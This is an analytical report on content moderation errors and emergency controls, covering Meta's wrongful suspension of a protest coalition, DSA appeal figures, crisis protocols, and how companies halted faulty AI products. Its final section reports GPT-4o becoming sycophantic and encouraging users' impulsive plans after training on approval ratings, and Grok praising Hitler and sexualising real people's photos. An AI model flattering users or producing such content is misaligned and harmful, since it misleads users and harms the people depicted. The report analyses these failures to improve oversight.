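Meta's explanation changed over the weekend. It first told the coalition that it had "made a bad call", according to Common Dreams' *Fears of Big Tech Censorship Grow*. Just after 6 p.m., Meta spokesman Andy Stone blamed very frequent posting, sharing or commenting. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. On Sunday, Stone instead blamed a tool based on the AI model Claude, which had been reading posts and profiles at about four times the earlier rate and looked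 like bot traffic. Stone said an automated re-review about an hour later had detected the mistake.

The second explanation fits the known facts better. UA.News' *No Kings says Meta does not plan to change policy*, which summarises reporting by Ars Technica, reports that the coalition's social media team confirmed using Claude to search for keywords and hashtags. Ars Technica found no evidence that the Trump administration had asked for the suspension or that Meta's staff had acted for political reasons. But the incorrect first explanation had already given critics a reason to distrust the second. Common Dreams' *The Public Deserves Answers* reports that the coalition demanded the enforcement logs in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

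If the second explanation is right, the suspension was also a poor response. The suspicious activity was reading, which doesn't require a public page. Meta could have slowed or blocked the tool's requests and left the page up. That would have dealt with a real bot and done the coalition little harm.

The coalition says Meta told it on 30 October that the company had no plans to change the policy behind the suspension. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, suggested human review of election content or an emergency channel for appeals. An emergency channel might have shortened the lockout, but only a check before the suspension could have kept the account online all afternoon.

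### Telling users, restarting and reviewing

The first message to users should contain only what staff know. On Saturday evening, Meta could have said that its software had suspended the account by mistake, that access was back, and that engineers were looking for the cause, a statement that would still have been true on Sunday.

Users should not have to appeal a decision that the platform already knows is wrong. People who never appealed also need a message, because some won't have noticed the removal and others will think they broke a rule. The message should say which post or account the mistake affected, that the strike is gone, and what the platform could not repair.

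The decisions that staff have just corrected are a good test of the repaired classifier before it restarts. On the hypothetical platform, it should not flag the 7,300 innocent posts that staff restored, but should still flag nearly all of the 19,000 violating ones. Engineers can then apply it to 5% of traffic and check its removals there. Because a halted classifier removes nothing, a low error count during the halt doesn't show that the repair worked.

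Reviewers should ask why each safeguard failed as well as what caused the fault. At Discord, repairing the bug would not explain why nobody noticed that thousands of cleared accounts were still banned. In the cartoon case, the alarm worked, but the Board could not establish whether the engineers had passed it to the people who could correct the bank. That problem calls for a named owner and a deadline more than another alarm. Staff can test each repair by deliberately reintroducing the same fault a month later.

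### What the figures on appeals show

Companies rarely publish how many wrongful decisions they find and reverse after a fault. The best public figures concern appeals in the European Union. Under the Digital Services Act, users can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body. Since early 2026, platforms have had to report their figures in a common format, which makes comparison easier, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

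| Source and period | Cases decided | Share that went against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, complaints to platforms in the law's first two years | 165 million | 30% |
| Maynard, complaints to very large platforms, second half of 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Maynard, disputes before independent bodies, second half of 2025 | 7,770 | 85% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026, content reviewed | 2,907 | 59% |
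| Appeals Centre Europe, same period, with default decisions | 10,285 | 88% |

The first row comes from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The next two come from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of the first reports in the new format. The last two use counts from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers one of the independent bodies.

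The figures show that platforms reverse many decisions on appeal, but not how often the original decisions were wrong. On a hypothetical platform where wronged users are ten times as likely to appeal as users who broke a rule, reviewers would grant 39% of appeals if only 6% of removals were wrongful. If both groups appealed equally often, the same 39% would mean that 39% of removals were wrongful. Readers can't tell from the reports which case is closer to the truth.

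Comparisons between platforms have the same problem. TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions that users challenged, and YouTube reversed less than 10%. YouTube may make fewer mistakes, review appeals less carefully or receive more unfounded ones. It imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints in the half-year, which suggests that such appeals partly explain its lower rate. The 39% excludes Google Search, which received 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes.

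A rejected appeal doesn't prove that the original decision was right, because a reviewer who sees only the post may repeat the software's mistake. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram don't appear to let users add explanations or evidence to an appeal.

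Much of the 85% figure for independent bodies probably reflects default decisions rather than findings that the platform was wrong. Appeals Centre Europe can decide for the user by default when a platform doesn't supply the disputed content, and it did so in 7,378 cases. When its staff could examine the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, a figure that includes complaints about harmful posts that a platform had left up. For removed posts alone, it was 52%. People also cared enough about these disputes to pursue them, so the cases don't represent ordinary moderation.

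The biggest gap in undoing faulty decisions is in account suspensions. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but got enough content to review fewer than 150, and it overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed. Its decisions took 65 days on average. They are not binding, and platforms don't consistently report whether they have carried them out, so a user who wins by default may still not get the account back.

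A more useful figure for a platform to publish would be the share of wrongful removals still in force a month later. The platform could estimate this by having reviewers judge a random sample of month-old removals without seeing the software's decision. On the invented platform, the share would be about 90% on an ordinary day.

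## Changing automated enforcement during a crisis and changing it back

During a riot or war, staff may have to change a platform's settings temporarily, and they can make or reverse the change at the wrong time. Meta was slow to introduce emergency settings in one crisis and kept them for months in another. In the winter of 2020–21, it withdrew many of its emergency settings before a mob attacked the US Capitol.

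A platform can write and test a list of temporary measures before a crisis. The list should state what each measure changes, what triggers it, which places and rules it covers, and how it ends. Otherwise, staff on duty have to invent measures while violence is spreading, and they are unlikely to plan how to withdraw them.

### The usual measures

| Temporary measure | What it does | Whom it can harm by mistake |
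|---|---|---|
| Lower removal threshold | Removes posts that the classifier is less sure about | Witnesses, reporters and people who condemn the violence |
| Demotion of borderline posts | Shows fewer people the posts that come close to breaking a rule | Authors of lawful posts, who may never find out |
| Demotion of widely shared posts | Slows whatever is spreading fastest | People who need an urgent warning |
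| Forwarding limit | Reduces how often people can pass on a message | Families and aid groups sharing advice |
| Changed or suspended feature | Hides friends lists or reduces search suggestions, for example | People who use the feature for ordinary purposes |
| Suspended penalties | Removes a post without adding a strike | Targets of repeat offenders who keep their accounts |
| Relaxed prohibition | Allows posts that the platform normally bans | Victims who appear in the footage |

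Meta's *How We Adapt Our Systems In Response To Heightened Risk* (2022) describes most of the restrictive measures. The company may also demote accounts that have recently and repeatedly broken its rules, and posts that probably break a rule but are awaiting review. Hiding friends lists makes it harder for strangers to identify a person's contacts.

Forwarding limits slow the spread of messages without anyone having to judge their content. In the epidemic-like model of harmful posts considered earlier, a post that directly provokes 0.75 others on average starts a chain averaging 4 posts. If a limit cut that 0.75 to 0.6, the average chain would shrink to 2.5 posts. But Meta acknowledges that the limit also slows useful messages, and stronger demotion affects posts that the software has misjudged.

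The last two rows of the table make enforcement more lenient, which helps people who post footage of a war as evidence or news.

### What a late start and a late finish cost

Suppose riots break out in a country where the invented platform normally removes 1,000 posts a day for incitement, 30 of them wrongly. Staff lower the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85, and the software removes another 800 posts a day, 240 of them wrongly. The extra removals are wrong 30% of the time, ten times the usual rate, because the classifier rated these posts less likely to be incitement.

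As with the choice of a safe state, the answer depends on *h*, the relative harm of leaving up a violating post. Someone who sets *h* at 0.25 for political speech accepts at most 20% wrongful removals, so in normal times the lower threshold does more harm than good. During a riot, the same person might consider leaving up a violating post as bad as wrongly removing a permitted one, because a post that gives a time and place can bring a crowd to a mosque. With *h* at 1, the limit rises to 50% and the lower threshold is justified. When the riot ends, *h* falls again and the threshold should go back up.

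The cost of each delay follows from the same figures, with one wrongful removal as the unit of harm:

- During the riot, the lower threshold prevents 560 units of harm a day and causes 240, a net gain of 320. Starting a week late therefore costs 2,240 units.
- After the riot, it prevents only 140 units a day and still causes 240, a net loss of 100. Leaving it on for 23 days too long costs 2,300 units.

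A late start does more damage per day than a late finish, but the delay is usually short because people can see the violence. A late finish can go on for months, doing a little damage each day. These results are sensitive to *h*. If leaving up a violating post during the riot were four times as bad as a wrongful removal, starting a week late would do 14,000 units of damage, as much as finishing 140 days late.

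### YouTube's reliance on software in 2020

In March 2020 the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers out of their offices, and the company let software remove more videos without human review. YouTube announced that this would cause more mistakes. It generally didn't issue strikes for videos removed this way unless it was highly confident that they broke its rules.

| YouTube's published figures for 2020 | January–March | April–June |
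|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 49% |

Removals nearly doubled from the first quarter to the second, while reinstatements almost quadrupled. The 160,000 videos reinstated in the second quarter were only 1.4% of removals, but that share understates the mistakes because few people appeal. If one wronged user in ten appealed, as on the invented platform, about 14% of removals in the second quarter were wrongful, compared with 7% in the first.

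In September 2020 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was returning more decisions to human reviewers. The reversal was only partial, since software had done most of the detection before the pandemic and continued to do so. The measure was also unusually easy to end because it made up for missing staff, who could come back, whereas a platform that lowers its thresholds because of a war has no such obvious signal for when to restore them.

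### Facebook's "break glass" measures

Facebook prepared emergency measures for the US election of November 2020, which it called "break glass" after the panels that protect fire alarms. They included demoting posts that its software predicted might be misinformation, limiting the reach of live videos about the election, and no longer recommending political groups. A research team led from the University of Massachusetts Amherst put the number of emergency changes to the news feed at 63.

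Facebook withdrew many of the measures after election day. In December, for instance, it ended a temporary change that gave established news publishers more weight in the feed. Supporters of President Donald Trump were still disputing the result, and on 6 January 2021, when Congress met to certify it, a mob stormed the Capitol. Internal documents disclosed by former employee Frances Haugen show that Facebook restored some of the withdrawn measures that day.

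In October 2021, after the disclosures, Facebook defended itself by saying it had adjusted the measures in line with signals on the platform and information from law enforcement. It said it had kept the measures it still needed through February, and that people were wrong to blame the attack on its withdrawing the others. Facebook is right that nobody can attribute the attack to a change in ranking, because the rioters had many sources of encouragement, including the president.

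The timing is harder to defend. The date Congress would certify the result was public, and certification was the last formal step at which the losing side could hope to interfere. If staff had listed the known dates on which the risk might return, they would have had a reason to keep the measures until after the inauguration on 20 January. The calculation above dealt with measures that end too late. These ended too early, and a rule that ends every measure quickly would make this failure more common.

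### Did the measures reduce misinformation?

The best-known experiment on Facebook's feed happened to overlap with the emergency measures. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some consenting users a chronological feed for three months from late September 2020, while the others kept Facebook's ordinary ranking. The chronological feed contained over two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources but had no detectable effect on users' political attitudes. Many readers concluded that Facebook's ranking protects people from misinformation.

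Bagchi and colleagues (2024) dispute this conclusion in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They point out that Facebook changed its ordinary ranking during the experiment, when it introduced emergency measures around the election. They estimate that these measures cut the share of misinformation in users' feeds by about a quarter. The comparison group therefore saw less misinformation than usual, which made the chronological feed look worse than it would have at other times.

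The experiment remains good evidence about those three months, because the criticism doesn't undermine its random assignment. But the criticism does limit what anyone can infer about the ranking Facebook used before and after them. The estimate of a quarter is weaker for a separate reason: it comes from comparing periods, and the supply of misleading news also changes once people have voted. The comparison can't fully separate that change from the effect of the ranking.

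If the estimate is roughly right, the measures reduced the amount of misinformation people saw. Neither study examined whether they prevented any violence. A platform could learn more by keeping a small random group of users on the normal settings when it introduces a measure, as engineers do with staged releases. This would be hard to justify for measures against posts that may incite violence, but the risk is small for a change such as giving extra weight to established publishers.

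### Lowered thresholds after 7 October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, violent content surged on Meta's platforms. Meta lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers removed posts for hate speech, incitement and bullying, according to the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*. The change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in every language. Meta described it as temporary, but it had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December.

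The war was still going on, so the 65 days don't prove that Meta kept the change too long. But a threshold chosen for the surge of the first days needs a fresh decision once that surge gives way to the slower flow of a long war.

Software removed an Instagram post that showed Palestinians, including children, lying dead or injured after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It removed the post based on a classifier score and then rejected the user's appeal, all without human review. The Oversight Board says the lower threshold for graphic content may have contributed to the removal. Meta restored the post with a warning screen after the Board took up the case.

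Human review of such appeals need not take many people. In the riot example, about 24 of the 240 wronged users would appeal each day, along with about 6 of the 560 others, and one reviewer could decide those 30 appeals in an hour. A real war produces far more appeals, but a platform that lowers its threshold is knowingly making its software less accurate, so it should reserve reviewers for the extra errors beforehand.

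Meta handled penalties better. It was also using matching banks to remove copies of videos that its specialists had judged to be violations, but it withheld the strikes that would normally follow. The Oversight Board approved of withholding strikes because people who shared a video to condemn the attack lost the post but did not risk losing their account.

### A rule that changed for some users first

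One of the banked videos showed a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. Meta normally bans images of identifiable victims at the moment of a terrorist attack, even if the person sharing them condemns the attack. At first the ban protected the hostages' dignity and denied Hamas publicity. But families soon began sharing the videos to plead for the hostages' release, and others shared them to answer claims that the attack had never happened.

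| Date in 2023 | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| 7 October | Began removing all such videos |
| About 20 October | Allowed them with a warning screen, but only from accounts in its cross-check programme |
| 16 November | Allowed them from everyone, but only in new posts |
| 5 December | Told the public about the exception |

Meta said it imposed the first restriction because its review capacity was uncertain. For nearly four weeks, an account on the cross-check list could share a video that a hostage's cousin could not. The Oversight Board objected that cross-check is supposed to prevent mistakes, not give selected users more permissive rules. Meta could have limited the number of posts in other ways, such as by first letting everyone share only a few well-known videos.

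The relaxed rule applied only to new posts, which caused a second problem. The user in the Board's case had posted the video about a week after the attack, so it stayed down after the rule changed. A platform that relaxes a temporary rule has to review the posts it removed under that rule, much as it does after a fault.

### A week's delay in the British riots

Meta has had a formal procedure for crises since August 2022, created on the Oversight Board's recommendation. Meta's *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2022) describes it as a framework for assessing the risk of imminent harm and choosing a response. The public description contains no criteria for activating or ending the protocol.

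The protocol did not start promptly in the summer of 2024. On 29 July a teenager killed three girls at a dance workshop in Southport, in northern England. False claims that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online, and one post making the claim was shared more than six million times. Riots began on 30 July, when a crowd threw bricks and petrol bombs at a mosque, and continued until 7 August.

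Meta designated the whole United Kingdom a temporary high-risk location on 6 August, the day before the riots ended, and kept the designation until 20 August. Under the designation, it removed calls to bring weapons to any place in the country or to force entry into high-risk locations. The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) found that the designation came too late, because false claims and calls to gather had already spread in the first hours and days.

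Meta told the Board that before then it had set up a working group and, within hours, had labeled and demoted several posts that gave a false name for the attacker, based on fact-checkers' ratings. But measures against a false name do little to address calls for violence.

The Board's three cases suggest that an earlier start alone would not have been enough. One post, from 31 July, called for people to smash mosques and burn buildings where migrants lived. It violated Meta's ordinary rules, but software reviewed the users' reports and left it up. The other two posts were probably AI-generated images. One showed a giant man in a British flag T-shirt chasing Muslim men, with a time and place for a protest, and the other showed four Muslim men, one of them waving a knife, chasing a toddler. After the Board selected the cases, Meta's specialists reviewed both images and still found no violation.

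Even if the protocol had been active on 30 July, all three posts might have stayed up. The Oversight Board therefore made two separate recommendations. The first was that Meta define core criteria that trigger the protocol as soon as they are met. The second was that, during a crisis, in-house experts see posts that could lead to imminent violence and give ordinary reviewers temporary guidance on how to read them, including any images.

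### When the protocol is active but little changes

In June 2025, during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, Meta activated the protocol on time. It designated Iran at the start of the war, and Israel had been designated since October 2023. On 15 June, a Facebook page posing as a news outlet published an AI-generated video of ruined buildings, supposedly live from the Israeli city of Haifa. The video received more than 700,000 views.

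Six users reported the video nine times, but no person at Meta reviewed it. A classifier sent it to outside fact-checkers the day it appeared, but they never reviewed it either. According to the Oversight Board, activating the protocol had not changed the automated systems, which assessed the video with their usual models and thresholds. Meta's policy team examined the video only after the Board selected the case, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

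The Oversight Board decided in March 2026 that Meta should have labelled the video as high-risk AI content, but not removed it. The Indian Express' *AI deepfakes during war* reports that the decision came during another war on Iran, which was producing a new wave of such videos. In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the Board asks for a new option in the protocol to assign staff to look for dangerous misinformation instead of waiting for outside partners to report it.

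Keeping the thresholds unchanged may have been right. The video was misleading, but the Board agreed that it was unlikely to cause imminent violence, so lowering the removal threshold would have been the wrong response. Assigning more reviewers to fast-spreading posts would have been better. But neither users nor staff could tell from "the protocol is active" what was different. By June 2025, Israel had been under a crisis designation for 20 months, and an alert that lasts that long can easily become normal.

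The case also shows a problem with limiting a measure to content from certain places. The page's user was in the Philippines, and a measure like that of October 2023, which covered content from Israel and Gaza, would have missed a video about Haifa posted from Manila. For incitement, where readers might act usually matters more than where the author lives.

### A crisis that called for looser rules

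Meta's normal rules became a problem in Syria in late November 2024, when the armed group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham began the offensive that overthrew President Bashar al-Assad within two weeks. Meta lists the group as a dangerous organisation, so it removed posts that shared speeches by the group's leaders without adding comment. It took down a journalist's video of a commander within 15 minutes and another user's picture with an excerpt from a speech within minutes. Both accounts received severe strikes and could no longer broadcast live.

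The Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025) ordered Meta to restore both posts. Most members thought civilians needed news of the advance for their safety, while Assad's government controlled the traditional media and could post freely. A minority disagreed because the speeches contained orders to kill and little practical information. The objection is serious, although the commanders were addressing fighters who already had their orders.

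Meta had designated Syria a crisis in early December, but it relaxed the rule only on 25 February 2025, after the group's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had become interim president. Reviewers could then leave up his official communications. Meta did not publish this guidance, so a Syrian journalist could not know that the rule had changed and might have avoided quoting the country's president for fear of a strike. (Disclosure is partly a matter of keeping proper records, but in this case people could not benefit from the relaxed rule without knowing about it.)

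The Board asked Meta to add to the protocol the power to suspend such prohibitions, or the strikes for violating them, and to announce every use of that power. In *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict*, Meta commits only to evaluating whether this is feasible.

### What Meta has changed

Meta has changed how reviewers escalate posts during a crisis but has refused to add automatic triggers. The June 2025 response in Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024) describes a separate Crisis Assessment Framework, which the company updated in the summer of 2024. Operations staff check how much user reports have increased, whether the standard tools can track the trend, and whether normal enforcement is still accurate and fast enough. They used the framework for the March 2025 protests in Türkiye and the India-Pakistan conflict that May.

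By March 2026 Meta had also finished central instructions that tell ordinary reviewers which posts to pass to specialists, including images that could lead to imminent violence. The instructions address part of the Board's second recommendation.

Meta decided to take no further action on the first. It argues that the protocol already balances speed with consistency, draws on consultations with more than 50 outside experts, and must stay flexible because conditions change quickly.

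Flexibility is a good reason not to let a formula choose every measure, but a weaker reason not to let one start the process. A fixed rule could require someone at Meta to be working on a crisis within the first hour, while staff kept full discretion over what to do in the second. In Britain, the discretionary approach took a week, even though a mosque was attacked on the first evening.

### Emergency powers in the EU's Digital Services Act

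A platform might also have to act because a regulator orders it to. Article 36 of the Digital Services Act gives the European Commission this power over platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Lawmakers added it in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. It works in steps:

1. A crisis must exist, which means that extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it.
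2. The European Board for Digital Services, which consists of national regulators, recommends action.
3. The Commission may then require one or more companies to assess whether their services contribute significantly to the threat, to take effective and proportionate measures against it, and to report on the results.
4. The company chooses the specific measures. The Commission can discuss them with the company and ask it to reconsider any that are ineffective or disproportionate.
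5. The requirements last for at most three months. On the regulators' recommendation, the Commission can end them early or extend them by up to three months.

The Commission must also publish its decision and report to the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

In April 2022, European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups, and other organisations objected to an earlier draft. They argued that it would let the Commission declare an emergency by itself and influence what people could say during it, and that an executive body should not have that power without strict limits. The final text partly addresses this objection with the regulators' recommendation and the three-month limit, but the definition of a crisis remains broad and no court has to approve a decision beforehand.

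Through 2025 the Commission had never used Article 36. After the October 2023 attack, it instead sent several platforms requests for information and issued a non-binding recommendation to member states about coordinating their response. The Article 36 procedure is probably too slow for the first days of a riot, since regulators have to agree on a recommendation before the Commission can decide anything. It suits a long crisis better, such as a pandemic or a war.

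Under Article 48, the Commission can prepare for crises by starting work on voluntary protocols if the regulators recommend it. Platforms help write and test these protocols, which might call for displaying official information prominently, naming an emergency contact or assigning more staff. Each protocol must set out the circumstances it covers, each participant's role, how to activate it, how to determine its duration, how to protect fundamental rights, and how to report publicly after it ends.

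In November 2025, as part of the European Democracy Shield programme, the Commission announced that it would prepare an incidents and crisis protocol under the Act. Its stated purpose is to help authorities coordinate and react quickly to large information operations, including cross-border ones. Platforms would still need their own lists, because they have to respond to local violence that no European authority would call a crisis. The required contents of an Article 48 protocol are a good template for such a list, and they are more specific than anything Meta has published about its own.

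### Separate rules for starting and ending

It works badly to start and end a measure based on the same signal, such as whether reports of incitement are above a limit, because the two decisions carry different risks and rely on different information. At the start, staff know little and each day of delay is very harmful. Later they know much more, but nobody feels any urgency about changing a setting that seems to be working.

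The start should therefore need little evidence. On the invented platform, either of two events could be enough:

- Police or two reliable news organisations confirm mob violence or an attack on a place of worship.
- Reports of incitement from one country stay at three times their usual level for two hours, and reviewers find that a random sample of the reported posts contains more real violations than normal.

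The first rule would have started the measures in Britain on 30 July, though it is easy to write a rule that fits a crisis that has already happened. The sample in the second rule makes it harder for an organised group to trigger stricter moderation with false reports.

Rules this sensitive will cause false alarms. If each activation ends after 72 hours unless somebody renews it, a false alarm causes about 300 units of harm by the earlier figures, while a week's delay in a real riot causes 2,240. The rule is therefore worthwhile even with seven false alarms for every real crisis. The platform can reduce the harm further by holding the 800 extra posts for reviewers instead of removing them. Reviewing them would take about 15% of the staff's spare capacity, and six reviewers who read the language could do it in a little over half their working day.

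An emergency measure needs a deadline and someone who must justify extending it. Meta's published approach is to turn a measure off once the signals it tracks have returned to normal and the risk has subsided, but the measure can distort those signals. A lower threshold increases removals, so a platform that tracks removals could mistake the effect of its own setting for a continuing crisis. A forwarding limit can make the danger seem to be over when people are merely unable to share. Platforms would do better to count new posts that score above the *old* threshold, before the software acts on them, and combine this count with outside information such as police reports.

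| Decision | Rule on the invented platform | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Either trigger is enough; the incident lead can also start a measure without one | A week of discussion while violence spreads |
| First renewal, after 72 hours | The incident lead must confirm that the crisis is real | A false alarm that nobody cancels |
| Later renewals, every 14 days | The accountable executive must give a reason in writing | An emergency setting that becomes permanent |
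| Known dates | No measure may lapse within 14 days before a listed date, such as a verdict or the certification of a vote, without the executive's decision | Withdrawal just before the danger returns |
| Withdrawal | Staff raise the threshold in two steps, three days apart, and can reverse either step at once | A second wave that finds the platform unprepared |

The 14-day rule for known dates would have forced someone at Facebook to make a decision before 6 January 2021, though they might still have decided wrongly. The rule does not help in crises where no dates are known in advance. It also makes it slightly more likely that emergency measures will be withdrawn late, because there is nearly always another date that could be tense. The executive should therefore approve the list of dates at the start of the crisis and explain any later additions.

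Once the threshold has been restored, staff still have to deal with the posts that came down only because it was lower. If the platform removed them instead of holding them, a two-week crisis would leave 11,200 such posts, about 3,360 of which broke no rules. Using their spare capacity, reviewers could check them all in a little over two days. They should begin with footage that could serve as evidence, because a platform may not keep removed content for long. Meta told the Oversight Board that it retains such content for one year, and war crimes investigations often take much longer.

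## Interrupting systems that generate and publish content

Halting software that writes content is easier to tolerate than halting automated moderation, because it stops new content from the software. When moderation is halted, people keep posting and the platform has to do something with their posts. However, staff often halt content-writing software only after people have read its output.

### What changes when the software is the author

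A chatbot usually displays its answer while still writing it, so the reader sees the first sentence before anything can check the whole answer. A bot that replies publicly on a social network could wait a few seconds for a classifier to score each reply, but human reviewers can't read them all. If the invented platform added a bot that posted 10,000 replies an hour, the platform's reviewers would have enough spare capacity to read about 2% of them.

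The classifier can be much stricter with these replies than with users' posts, because blocking one doesn't silence anyone. If publishing a harmful reply is 50 times as bad as withholding a harmless one, the earlier formula for choosing a safe state implies that the filter is worth having even if 49 of every 50 replies it blocks are harmless, though no platform could accept that error rate for users' posts.

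Faults are harder to locate, though, because the cause may lie in the model, in the instructions (the text that a company adds to every conversation to tell the model how to behave), or in the product around them, such as an app that prints a summary under a newspaper's name. Engineers can return each of these to an earlier version, but this doesn't help if the feature has been faulty since launch, because no earlier version was safe.

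### Six controls, from narrowest to widest

| Control | How fast it takes effect | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | From the next reply if the filter exists, otherwise hours or days | A model that still writes the harmful material, and users looking for ways past the filter |
| Changed instructions | Usually from the next reply | The same model, whose training may outweigh the instructions |
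| Removal of a feature | Minutes if the company's servers control it, weeks if users need an update | Everything the feature has already produced |
| Removal of the right to post | Seconds or minutes | Old posts, and the same model in private chats |
| Return to an earlier model | About a day in OpenAI's case | The earlier model's own faults, and advice people have already followed |
| Full shutdown | Minutes, if every server obeys | Published copies, and users without a service they may depend on |

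The speeds are approximate and don't follow the order of the table. Revoking a bot's right to post affects all its public output, but takes only one change to one account and requires no diagnosis. A filter is narrower but may take days to build. It works best on material that is recognisable by itself, such as nudity or racial slurs. It works less well on false headlines, which can look just like true ones, and on flattery, which may become obvious only over a long conversation.

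### How long four halts took

| Case | Release or start | First known warning | First restriction | Wider restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's news summaries | Late October 2024 | 21 November | 16 January 2025, in test software | 27 January, for the public |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Before release | 27 April, new instructions | About 29 April, earlier model restored |
| Grok's public replies | 7 July 2025, 11 p.m. | The next morning | 8 July, about 3 p.m. | None needed |
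| Grok's image editing | 31 December 2025, when the misuse surged | By 5 January 2026 | 8 or 9 January, paying users only | 14 January, all users |

Apple's iPhone feature used AI to condense several notifications into one. On 21 November it turned a New York Times report about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested". In December, the week the feature reached Britain, an alert under the BBC's name included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and noted that the other two items in the alert were accurate.

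Apple did not respond until January, and then promised only to make clearer that AI had written the summaries, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. After more criticism, it switched them off for news and entertainment apps. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) dates the change in the test software to 16 January. MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 With Visual Intelligence and Notification Summary Improvements* (2025) reports that the public received it in a software update on 27 January. That was about six weeks after the BBC's complaint, and the last eleven days of the delay came from having no faster way to switch the summaries off.

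Apple had little reason to delay this halt. The phone could simply show the headlines that journalists had written, which is a better safe state than most halts have.

The summaries returned in test software in July 2025. Users now had to turn them on, and 9to5Mac describes a red warning that a summary may change a headline's meaning, as well as a way to report mistakes. Apple said it had also improved the summaries. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders had wanted them kept off until there was zero risk of a false headline, a standard no current model could meet. A maximum error rate on a sample of real headlines would be a fairer condition for restarting them, and more informative than a warning.

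An OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT so agreeable that it encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. Around that time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Staff changed ChatGPT's instructions late that night, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

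This order works well for a private chatbot that millions of people rely on, because the fast remedy provides partial protection until the slow one takes effect.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. A staged release detects only the faults that its measurements can pick up, and this one measured approval, which flattery produces. OpenAI had also begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial partly tested the model against the same signal that had probably helped make it sycophantic.

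OpenAI has since said that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a launch even when the metrics are good. It describes the earlier version it restored as more balanced. However, staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and no test before release measured it, so it is unclear how far the earlier version had the same problem.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code change on the night of 7 July had restored discarded instructions. Grok began to praise Hitler, and xAI stopped its replies after 16 hours. Staff had noticed the posts that morning, at least three hours before the replies stopped. They could have stopped the account from posting first and looked for the cause afterwards.

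xAI found the faulty instructions by experimenting with them. One told Grok to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. That sounds harmless, but according to xAI it was the main reason Grok went along with extremist posts in the same thread. So nobody can approve a new instruction just by reading it. Even an emergency edit needs a quick trial on recent posts, or the remedy may be the next fault.

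The discarded instructions were probably not the whole cause. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Merely undoing the change of 7 July would presumably have restored a version that still contained that line. Maginative quotes a post in which Musk said that several hours of work on the instructions had failed because of "too much garbage" in the underlying model.

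xAI combined several controls. It deleted posts and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), took steps to block hate speech before Grok could post it. People could still use the chatbot privately, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports. That was reasonable if the fault lay in the instructions for public replies, but much less so if Musk was right about the model.

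**Grok's image editing.** Six months later, Grok caused trouble by doing what users asked. After Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, people told the bot to undress real women and children in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. That is about 8,300 an hour, more than the invented platform's reviewers could check with a whole day's spare capacity. They would need nearly a year of spare capacity to check them all.

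The first restriction limited image generation to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported on 9 January. xAI reasoned that this would prevent anonymous abuse, but Grok would still make the same images for subscribers. On 14 January X announced that nobody, including subscribers, could use the Grok account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. According to DW, X also stopped users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal. That second block depends on the user's location, but the person harmed is the one in the picture, who may live somewhere else.

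A day later, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the editing block wasn't working yet. A halt should be dated from when outsiders try the feature and find it blocked, which may be later than the announcement. At the average rate of those nine days, each extra day meant another 200,000 images. Disabling all editing of photographs of people on the first day would have inconvenienced some users for a week or two, a small harm by comparison.

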